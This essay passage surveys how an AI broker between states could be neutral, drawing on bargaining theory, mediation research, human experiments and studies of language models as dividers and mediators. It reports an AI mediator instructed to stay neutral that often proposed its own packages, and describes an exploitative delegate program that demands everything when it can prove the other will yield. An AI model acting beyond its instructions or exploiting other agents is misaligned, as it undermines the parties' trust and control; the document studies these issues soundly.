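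The draft is meant to prevent human extinction, not to divide power fairly, but it would affect how power is divided. The two countries would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, so that decision-making power reflects geopolitical realities. The council might later add other powerful states. A country that had hoped to catch up through AI would have to accept both the cap and a council on which it might have no seat.

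## Aiming at an outcome or running a fair procedure

Governments that misreport their preferences, buy weapons or stall are trying to change the agreement that the broker's formula selects. A broker with no formula would give them less to manipulate. It could promise to treat both governments alike during the talks and let them decide the terms.

Outcome neutrality depends on the agreement the parties reach, while procedural neutrality depends on how the broker treats them as they work toward one. Mediator.ai takes the first approach by searching for the draft with the best Nash score, and Adri takes the second by leaving the terms to the parties.

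Mediators usually talk about impartiality, which is a little different from both aiming at an outcome and running a fair procedure. According to the United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), an impartial mediator runs a balanced process that treats all actors fairly and has no material interest in the outcome. An AI broker could give both sides equal time and still not be impartial if its owner stood to win the contract to rebuild the disputed region. The guidance adds that impartiality "is not synonymous with neutrality", because a UN mediator usually has a mandate to uphold certain universal principles. Mediators should tell the parties which laws and norms guide their work, and may withdraw if the deal taking shape conflicts with international law. So a UN mediator could treat two governments alike and still refuse to help them agree to expel a minority.

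### The case for a target

Governments can inspect a formula before they agree to use it. They can run it on old disputes and object to the baseline or the list of issues before talks start. If B thinks a war baseline rewards A's army, it can say so then. With a human mediator who relies on a private sense of fairness, B might not suspect a bias until it sees the proposal.

A formula also makes it easy to test a broker by swapping the parties' labels. In the war example, the formula with a war baseline gives A 0.75 of the region. If the testers exchange the two states' names throughout the file, so that B has the stronger army, the broker should give B 0.75. A broker that gives B less is responding to the name. A weighted Nash rule that favours A fails this test, and so does a language model that gives more weight to one country's documents than the other's.

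Even a war baseline passes the test, because the state with the stronger army gets 0.75 whatever its name. Real countries are also hard to relabel. A file about a Black Sea port makes little sense if Russia and Ukraine swap places, and a language model might recognise the original. Using invented countries avoids these problems, but it cannot show whether the model is prejudiced about real ones.

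The test can be too strict when the prize is indivisible. Peitler considers a symmetric problem whose only possible outcomes give the parties (0, 0), (1, 0.9) or (0.9, 1). Swapping the labels leaves the problem unchanged, so a broker that always picks one outcome will pick the same one again, and it passes only if that outcome is (0, 0), the worst for both. Peitler therefore requires only that the set of acceptable outcomes be symmetric. A tester should likewise check that the broker treats both good outcomes as acceptable, or picks each of them half the time.

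### The case for a procedure

A broker between states usually has no power to impose a deal. The United Nations guidance describes consent as critical to a durable result, and notes that mediators usually have a lot of freedom to propose how the talks should run, while their freedom to propose terms varies. A government that worked out the terms itself may also find them easier to defend at home.

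A procedure also needs fewer disputed inputs than a bargaining solution. The broker can give both sides equal time without knowing A's chance of winning a war or how much B minds risk. The parties can also add options that nobody put in the feasible set, such as a shared port authority, and bring in people whom a two-party formula leaves out. The guidance warns that talks involving only armed groups may send the signal that violence is rewarded.

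Many mediators would deny that anyone can engineer a peace agreement. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, reports this view and calls it outdated, since mediators already depend on machines to handle the large amounts of data that conflicts produce. But he also argues that knowledge from an AI system matters little if the people in a peace process do not accept it. A correct calculation would not bring two governments closer if one of them rejected it.

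### A lopsided deal that both sides accept

Suppose A and B agree that B will get a twentieth of the gas field. The four main bargaining solutions all give B at least a quarter. A broker committed to outcome neutrality would have to object, while one committed to procedural neutrality would first ask how B came to agree.

B might have a good reason, such as wanting A's help with a railway that is not on the agenda. In that case the deal is worth more to B than the broker estimated, and the formula gives the wrong result because its inputs are incomplete. Overruling B would then harm the state that the broker meant to protect.

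But B's negotiators might not know how much gas the field holds, and equal speaking time wouldn't fix that. Under the United Nations guidance, a good mediator ensures that the parties have enough knowledge and skill to negotiate with confidence, so even a procedural standard can require the broker to help one side more than the other. B's ministers might also expect a private reward from A, and the guidance cautions against assuming that the parties represent the wider public. Or B might have signed because it feared invasion, in which case a balanced agenda would not make its consent free.

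A reasonable compromise is to use the formulas to trigger a warning. The broker could tell both governments that the deal lies far outside the range the formulas give, explain which inputs it used, and ask whether they want to go ahead. If B still does, the broker should accept that decision unless the broker has evidence of a threat or a bribe. The broker would need to announce this check before the talks. Otherwise A could fairly complain that the broker had intervened for B just as B was about to sign.

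### Procedures that lead to the formulas

A fair procedure determines the result if the parties play it well. The best-known example is the alternating-offers game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or refuses and proposes another. Each refusal delays the deal and makes it worth a little less to both.

If both states know each other's payoffs, A opens with an offer just good enough that B gains nothing by refusing and proposing its own terms a round later. Suppose each refusal reduces both states' payoffs by 10 per cent. In the division example, A offers B 0.30 of the field. B could get 0.37 in the next round by refusing, but the delay would make that worth no more to B than 0.30 now. The table shows how the result changes with the size of this reduction.

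| Payoff lost with each refusal | B's share if A makes the first offer | B's share if B makes the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.34 |

When delay greatly reduces the payoffs, the state that speaks first has a large advantage, so this procedure would fail a label-swapping test unless a coin toss decided who opened. As the delays get shorter, both columns approach one third, which is B's share under the Nash solution. They do so because the two opening offers always have the same product of payoffs and lie on either side of the division with the largest product, and shorter delays move them both toward it.

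The more patient state also does better in this game. Suppose both states' payoffs equal their shares, so that the Nash solution is an equal split, but each refusal reduces the value of a deal by 1 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B. A then gets about two thirds. A government under sanctions might be in B's position, even though the broker gave both sides the same number of turns.

Peitler credits Hervé Moulin with a procedure, published in 1984, that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The parties bid probabilities for the right to propose a deal, and the higher bidder proposes one. The other party can accept it or name any deal it likes. If it names its own, that deal takes effect with the probability in the winning bid, and otherwise there is no deal.

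A high bid therefore gives the other side a strong fallback. In the division example, both states bid about 0.618. If A wins, B could refuse and have a 61.8 per cent chance of getting the whole field, so A has to offer B a share with a payoff of 0.618, which is 0.382 of the field. A lower bid would not help B. If B bid only 0.5, A could bid slightly more, offer B just over a quarter of the field and keep the rest.

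Peitler designed a procedure for relative utilitarianism. Each party proposes a deal and states how good it would be for each side, as a fraction of that side's best outcome. If the proposals differ, the one with the highest total goes to a vote. Each party can accept it or take a lottery that gives it its best outcome with a probability equal to its stated fraction. If a party refuses the deal, the other party gets nothing. Suppose A proposes nine tenths of the field for itself and claims that the rest is worth 0.4 to B. The rest is actually worth about 0.32 to B, so B takes the lottery and A gets nothing. Exaggerating therefore hurts the party that does it. The honest proposal with the highest total gives B a quarter of the field.

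B would get 1/3, 0.382 or 1/4 under these three procedures, none of which looks biased. A government should therefore work out what outcome a procedure would produce before agreeing to it. Procedures can also help a broker that is aiming for a particular outcome. For example, it could use Moulin's auction to aim for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution without asking either government to report its payoffs. But the two governments would have to know each other's payoffs well, and the broker would have to be willing to end the talks without a deal when the rules required it.

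### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, is an AI procedure that helps a small group find common ground. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about how people can reach agreement through discussion. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how much each member would agree with each one. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each member and combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs.

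*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system samples 16 drafts and keeps the winner of its simulated vote, repeating this until it has four statements. The members then rank those four themselves, criticise the winner, and vote again on revised versions.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred an AI system's statements to those of human mediators, and their opinions tended to converge during the discussion. These results may not carry over to treaties, because participants only had to endorse a paragraph, while governments bear the consequences of what they sign.

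The designers chose rankings over a sum of payoffs because, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) argues, a sum assumes that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's, and may reward people who overstate theirs. The essay also argues that if the model predicts some members' rankings less accurately, perhaps because they do not write in standard English, the result will favour the members whose rankings it predicts better. A broker trained mostly on English texts might likewise predict one government's rankings less accurately than the other's.

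With two states, one draft beats another only if both governments prefer it, and if they disagree the drafts tie. The Schulze method would therefore remove only the inefficient drafts and declare the rest joint winners. In the gas field dispute, every division of the whole field would tie, so the tie-break would decide the deal.

Chooi and colleagues object to using the Schulze method for larger groups because it lets a narrow majority override everyone else. The study found that the system gave minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers at first, and extra weight after the critiques, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this holds only on average. They propose a guarantee called the proportional veto core, under which a group of voters can block a statement if the share of possible statements they all prefer to it is larger than the share of voters outside the group.

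With two states, this rule lets either government block a draft if it prefers more than half of the others. In the gas field dispute, it leads to the same division as Echenique and Núñez's compromise, which is an equal split only if the possible drafts are spread evenly. Whoever sets up the model that writes the drafts can therefore choose the result. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable, and suggest, among other things, having the model write from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters. But if half of the drafts were written from A's viewpoint and gave it more than 0.6, and the other half were written from B's viewpoint and gave A less than 0.4, neither government could block any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6.

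Other critics question the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which consensus is a precondition of the right kind of discussion and not its goal. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining preferences all contain a view of what deliberation is for. The same applies to a broker between states, because a system that searches for the text most likely to win both signatures is aiming at an outcome. It might choose a vague treaty over a clear one that leaves some issues open.

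The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by proposing AI representatives that deliberate for them. These are similar to the AI delegates that Forethought proposed for negotiation, and they raise the question of what happens when delegates have different ideas of fairness.

### Disagreement about the rule

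Suppose A's delegate always demands what the Nash solution gives A, and B's delegate always demands what the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B. Each follows a respectable theory of fairness. In the division example, A's delegate demands 0.667 of the field and B's delegate demands 0.382. Together they demand about 1.05, more than the whole field, so the talks fail.

In 2021 Julian Stastny and colleagues found that learning algorithms that cooperate well when there is one obvious cooperative outcome can fail when there are several competing ones. Agents that could adapt to another agent's norm cooperated more often. But an agent that adapts too readily is easy to exploit, so some failures remained.

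Van Damme's game, in which each party names a rule, would settle the dispute in favour of the Nash solution, so B's delegate would have little reason to agree to play it. The delegates can also disagree about any method the broker suggests for choosing a rule.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflicts involving advanced AI, have looked for a way to limit the damage from such disagreements without resolving them. They build on Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's idea of safe Pareto improvements, in which agents commit in advance to change how they will act so that, whatever strategies they were going to use, nobody ends up worse off than they would have been without the commitment. For example, two states heading for war could commit to a lottery with the same odds as the war, which Powell noted would be better for both.

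Both states would prefer any lottery that gives A a chance of between 65 and 85 per cent to war, so they could fight over which lottery to use. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe strategies that avoid this second dispute and guarantee each party at least as much as it would get from its least favourite efficient deal.

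Suppose only two treaties are possible, one giving A 0.70 and B 0.30, and the other A 0.80 and B 0.20. A insists on 0.80 and B on 0.30, so without the guarantee they go to war. The guarantee gives A at least 0.70 and B at least 0.20, perhaps by leaving the last tenth of the region as a neutral zone. Both do better than in a war, and neither has accepted the other's idea of fairness. A can offer this without rewarding B's stubbornness, because B would also have got 0.20 by giving in.

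Macé and colleagues' result requires that the parties choose their commitments independently, can verify each other's commitments, perhaps by reading source code, and know each other's payoffs. It also assumes that neither party expects the other to bargain harder in response. Macé and colleagues call this assumption mild, but a government might doubt it, because its rival has less reason to give way once holding out no longer risks war.

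The guarantee is weak when bad deals are possible. If the two treaties were replaced by every division of the region, each state's least favourite efficient deal would give it nothing. Both states would prefer war to that, so the guarantee would do nothing to prevent it. The guarantee is much more useful against a nuclear war that both states would give up the whole region to avoid, because at worst they would both lose the region.

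*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) drops several of these assumptions, including that parties commit at the same time. It gives the example of a program that demands everything if it can prove that the other program will eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. A delegate that always settles would lose everything to this program, and publishing the delegate's code would only help the program prove that it could win. One protection the paper lists is for developers to put strong norms of impartiality or symmetry into a model specification (a document setting out how a model should behave) that outsiders can audit. If both delegates had the same symmetry norm, demands for nearly everything would be less likely, although the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky delegates would still disagree.

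### Biased mediators

Both kinds of neutrality assume that a broker should not take sides. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) argues that a mediator who favours one side can be more believable than a neutral one, at least when telling that side to make a concession.

In Kydd's model, A holds 0.6 of a disputed region and has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only B knows it. If the cost is below 0.2, B would rather fight than accept its present share. A mediator has information about whether B's cost is that low, and can pass it on to A. The information is right 60 per cent of the time. If A believes B is likely to fight, it offers more, and war becomes less likely.

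A mediator who cares only about preventing war will therefore always say that B is likely to fight. A knows this and ignores the warning. A mediator who partly shares A's preferences doesn't want A to give up land for nothing, so they have a reason to tell A when B is probably bluffing. A can then believe them when they say that B isn't bluffing. But the bias must not be too strong, because a mediator who valued the land more than A does would hide a real danger of war.

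Kydd compares two cases. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri did not believe him, and Haig later admitted that he sympathized with the British. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, and Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, accepted NATO's latest terms. Russian sources recalled telling Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he had reason to trust a friendly government. In a 2002 draft of the paper, Kydd added that NATO wanted a mediator biased against it because only such a mediator could convince Milosevic. Two cases cannot establish the theory, and Kydd notes a rival account in which the threat of invasion was not important to the outcome.

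The statistical evidence is mixed. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan that associated neutral interventions with longer conflicts. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006) found instead, in both a model and data on disputes, that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care about the terms, while the 2006 article counts a mediator as impartial if its preferred settlement lies between the two under consideration. Kydd's later *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* reached a similar conclusion about building trust between two parties in a single round of talks. To succeed, a mediator needs to care about the issue and have moderate preferences, and one that favours either side will fail.

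Other work gives different reasons to believe a mediator. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic governments face worse consequences for deceiving the parties because their media are more likely to expose it. *Biased Mediation* finds that parties will accept a moderately biased mediator when each side has important secrets, and that such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* finds that mediation efforts from 1989 to 2005 were more likely to produce an agreement when the mediators' biases balanced one another.

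Fey and Ramsay's finding about mediators who learn only from the parties holds whatever the mediator's preferences, so bias doesn't help a mediator that has no information of its own. They add in a note to *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* that if a mediator does know B's costs, A can believe an unbiased mediator that doesn't care whether there is a war, as well as a biased one. Few diplomats are unbiased and indifferent to war, but a program that reports what it knows might be.

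Kydd dismissed mediators that follow fixed instructions as automatons, and he thought that no real mediator who wanted peace would let talks fail just to keep the parties honest. His objection is weaker for an AI broker if both governments can verify its program. It still applies to a language model whose developers have trained it above all to prevent war, because A would have good reason to doubt its warnings. A broker that openly aimed at a particular division would be easier to believe, since it would have no reason to frighten A into conceding more than that division required.

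## What people and language models choose

A broker that proposes terms needs both governments to accept them, so it would help to know whether any bargaining solution matches what people agree to without being told to follow a formula. Most of the evidence comes from students dividing small sums, and some recent work tests AI systems as dividers, mediators and advisers.

### Equal money

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, sat 30 pairs of male students face to face and gave ten pairs each of three problems.

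- Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it equally.
- Ten pairs divided a dollar under a rule that one player could take no more than 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that player 37.5 cents, but all ten pairs again split the dollar equally, as the Nash solution predicts.
- Ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. A scale-invariant rule that splits a dollar equally must also split the chips equally, so that one player earns 60 cents and the other 30. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the first player and 40 to the second, and each earned 40 cents.

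Of the four main solutions, only the egalitarian one, with gains measured in cents, fits all three results. But two strangers splitting a dollar at a table may find it awkward to ask for more than half. Nydegger and Owen attribute the equal splits partly to a social norm of fairness, which rival governments may not share.

*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) describes a 1979 experiment in which anonymous players at separate computer terminals bargained over how to divide lottery tickets for personal prizes. The lottery design removes the effect of risk aversion. In some games the prizes were $1 each, and in others they were $1.25 for player 1 and $3.75 for player 2. Some games also capped player 2's share at 60 per cent. The table shows player 1's lead over player 2 in percentage points of the tickets, first as predicted by three rules and then as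 the average in the players' agreements.

| Game | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal expected money | Players knew both prizes (11 pairs) | Players knew only their own prize (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prizes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal prizes, player 2 capped | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| Unequal prizes | 0 | 0 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| Unequal prizes, player 2 capped | 0 | 25 | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

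Players who knew both prizes moved much of the way towards equal money. Players who knew only their own prize stayed close to an equal split of the tickets. That split fits the Nash solution, but also a simpler habit of halving whatever is being divided. Roth and Malouf ran a further experiment to separate these explanations, and found systematic violations of scale invariance even when players did not know each other's prizes.

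The information a broker reveals may therefore affect which division the parties find fair. Two governments that don't know what the gas field is worth to each other might agree to split it equally, but one might object to the same deal after learning how much more it was worth to the other side.

### Needs and tastes

People also care why a share is worth more to one party. In 1984 Menahem Yaari and the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem a problem in which Jones and Smith have to share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit.

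If Jones takes eight grapefruit and Smith takes everything else, both get 800 milligrams. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give this division, and 82 per cent of respondents considered it the most just. If neither gets any fruit without a deal, the Nash solution gives Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, so Jones gets 1,200 milligrams and Smith gets 600.

Other respondents read a version about taste. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and disliked avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. Only 28 per cent gave Jones eight grapefruit, and about a third gave him all 12.

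The payoffs have the same structure in both versions, so any rule that is scale invariant or uses these numbers as a common unit must divide the fruit the same way in both. Many respondents divided it differently, which supports the objection that payoffs leave out something relevant to fairness. A broker might face the same objection if it treated one state's drinking water like another's export crop. But the respondents were judging other people's shares, and they knew exactly what each person needed, which a broker would not.

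### When one side can walk away

In the problems so far, neither side had a better fallback than the other. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) varied the fallbacks, the value of the good and the limits on what players could earn. In each round, the 210 participants, nearly all students in Paris and Tokyo, had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens with a new partner. They could chat and make any offer they liked. Players earned real money from the eggs their hens laid. Some players' hens laid twice as many eggs as others', and some players paid a heavy tax on earnings above a limit.

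About 86 per cent of pairs reached a deal, and 99 per cent of the deals used up all the hens. When the two players were in identical positions, 86 per cent of pairs in Paris and 93 per cent in Tokyo split the hens equally. A tax that left the usual deal possible had no clear effect on what people agreed, which supports independence of irrelevant alternatives. A tax that ruled out the usual deal generally left the taxed player worse off, as individual monotonicity requires.

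The bargainers' behavior was therefore consistent with both of the axioms that distinguish the Nash solution from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it violated scale invariance, which the two solutions share. A player whose hens laid twice as many eggs typically got fewer hens. Both solutions predicted the deals poorly.

Many players also accepted less than they would have had by walking away, an outcome ruled out by every solution that respects the disagreement point. In one problem, the stronger player earned 2 units of money per hen and would keep 90 hens if the talks failed, while the weaker player earned 1 unit per hen and would keep 30.

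| | Hens (stronger, weaker) | Money (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 90, 30 | 180, 30 |
| Nash solution | 105, 45 | 210, 45 |
| Equal money | 50, 100 | 100, 100 |
| Deal-me-out | 90, 60 | 180, 60 |

The most common agreement was an equal split of the money, although it left the stronger player 80 units worse off than no deal. Only 48 per cent of the agreements in this problem left both players at least as well off as no deal. However, the students rarely split the money equally when the stronger player would have had to give up 62 per cent or more of what they would get without a deal.

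The last row of the table shows a rule called deal-me-out. It starts from an equal split and uses each side's fallback only as a minimum, like the broker that gave A 0.65 of the region in the war example. Across all 12 problems, it came closest on average to what people agreed to.

This is the best laboratory support for that approach, but in 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker player refused to take less than the stronger one, even when the offer beat the weaker player's fallback. Refusing cost these students a few coins. A government with its cities at risk might be less stubborn, or its voters might punish it for accepting less than its rival. The experimenters also assigned the fallbacks at random, so the stronger players may have given up their advantage more easily than a state would give up the advantage of an army it had paid for.

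### Which of Kalai's solutions?

In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* (2023), Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello tested Kalai's 1977 proportional solution, which is the egalitarian solution when both parties have equal weight. They left out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution because it responds to a shortage of money much as the Nash solution does. Steinerberger nevertheless cites their experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

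The subjects were undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree how much of a good the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. The quantity determined the total gain, and the payment divided it between them. With 315 tokens, the buyer could afford any sensible deal. With 60 or 30, the buyer could not afford the quantity that would create the largest total gain. In those cases the buyer's largest possible gain exceeded the seller's, and the bargaining rules prescribed different deals.

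The table gives the gains in points for buyer and seller. The Kalai–Smorodinsky column applies that rule to the experiment's own payoff functions.

| Buyer's tokens | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.5, 51.5 | 51.1, 51.0 |
| 60 | 58.2, 33.3 | 60.0, 32.2 | 41.7, 41.7 | 42.1, 40.7 |
| 30 | 54.4, 19.6 | 56.9, 17.7 | 26.0, 26.0 | 28.1, 25.1 |

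The agreements match the egalitarian solution closely, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fits them slightly worse than the Nash solution does. Equality also lowered the pairs' combined earnings. With 30 tokens, the average pair earned 53 points in total, while the Nash solution would have given them 74.

The screen showed both players' earnings for every possible offer, so equal gains were easy to find. A broker between states would have no such agreed figures. Both players got nothing without a deal, so the experiment cannot distinguish the egalitarian solution from deal-me-out.

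People do not always choose equal division. Duffy and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Galeotti and others in which pairs chose among a few fixed allocations, and a substantial share preferred an unequal one with a larger total. Hey and Suckling (2006) gave pairs a choice between an option favouring one player, an option favouring the other, and a compromise that Nash's axioms rule out. Pairs often chose the compromise.

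Norms can also change with practice. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues conditioned groups of subjects to use four different bargaining solutions and then let them keep playing. In the long run, the median player behaved like someone maximising earnings, often to within a fraction of a penny. States that have negotiated with each other for decades may behave more like these experienced players than like students splitting a dollar for the first time.

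### How models divide

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, argue that people fix on opening offers and settle too early, and that models trained on records of human negotiations reproduce the poor results. On one set of human negotiations, standard generative models scored close to zero against the Nash solution. Singh and colleagues built a model that generates payoffs and steers them towards the Nash solution in the last steps. It scored 54 per cent on that set and 89 per cent on another.

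Some of the gap is waste, because many of the human deals could have been better for both sides. But scoring deals against the Nash solution also treats a deliberate choice of equality as a failure.

Language models do not reliably share people's sense of a fair division either. In 2025 Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna asked several models to allocate goods, and the models' choices did not match human preferences. The models also failed to use money to even out unequal allocations. Some did much better when they picked from a list of options instead of writing their own.

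A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. In 2024 Bryan Li and colleagues asked models who owned 251 disputed territories, using the claimants' own languages, and got many inconsistent answers. The study tested what the models recalled about ownership, not how they would divide the land, and those models are now old. Still, it suggests a way to test any broker that takes ownership as its baseline, which is to submit the same file in both governments' languages and compare the proposals.

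### AI mediators in a quarrel over a jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compares AI with human mediators. Each of the 164 human participants played an online seller in a dispute with an angry buyer (GPT-4o), who believed the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, two negative reviews and an apology. Sellers divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered to them, and earned a bonus for getting what they valued. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had an AI mediator based on GPT-5. Both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' priorities.

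| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Share of the disputants' messages after which the mediator suggested a trade-off | 38% | – | 7% |

The differences in the failure rate could easily be due to chance. The AI's advantage over human mediators in the two sides' combined points was larger when the sides' priorities differed more and they could gain more by trading. This increase was only marginally significant. Another language model's ratings of sellers' negative emotion fell after the AI's messages but did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages.

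The AI's trade-off suggestions are the clearest result, and they bear on neutrality because the developers had told the AI to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, yet it often proposed specific packages. Hale and Gratch conclude that language models may tend towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions. When they analysed each side separately, the AI's advantage in high-potential disputes was statistically significant for the sellers but not for the buyers. The buyers' result was in the same direction, so this is not evidence of bias, but the experiment was not designed to test whether the mediator's packages favoured one side.

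The human mediators were novices, and Hale and Gratch say that high-stakes use would require a comparison with trained mediators. The buyer was a program with fixed priorities, and a seller who walked away lost at most a $3 bonus. Neither party was like a government, which can answer a bad offer with force.

### Advice on real conflicts

In June 2025 the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT) gave six language models prompts based on real conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico, but it did not measure outcomes. Two teams of five researchers scored the advice from 0 to 10 on each of ten dimensions, including due diligence and warning the user about risks. The average total was 27 out of 100. Google's Gemini scored highest with 37.8, followed by Grok with 32.1, ChatGPT with 24.8, Mistral with 23.3, Claude with 22.3 and DeepSeek with 20.7.

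IFIT judged the models by its own professional standards and used its own staff as graders, though a panel of its experts from ten countries reviewed the findings. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, so the scores are out of date. IFIT thought some of the problem came from the general instructions developers give their models, which developers could change quickly.

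IFIT's main complaint was that the models gave advice without making the basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential. A broker that skipped those checks could correctly apply the Nash or egalitarian formula to a dispute it had misunderstood.
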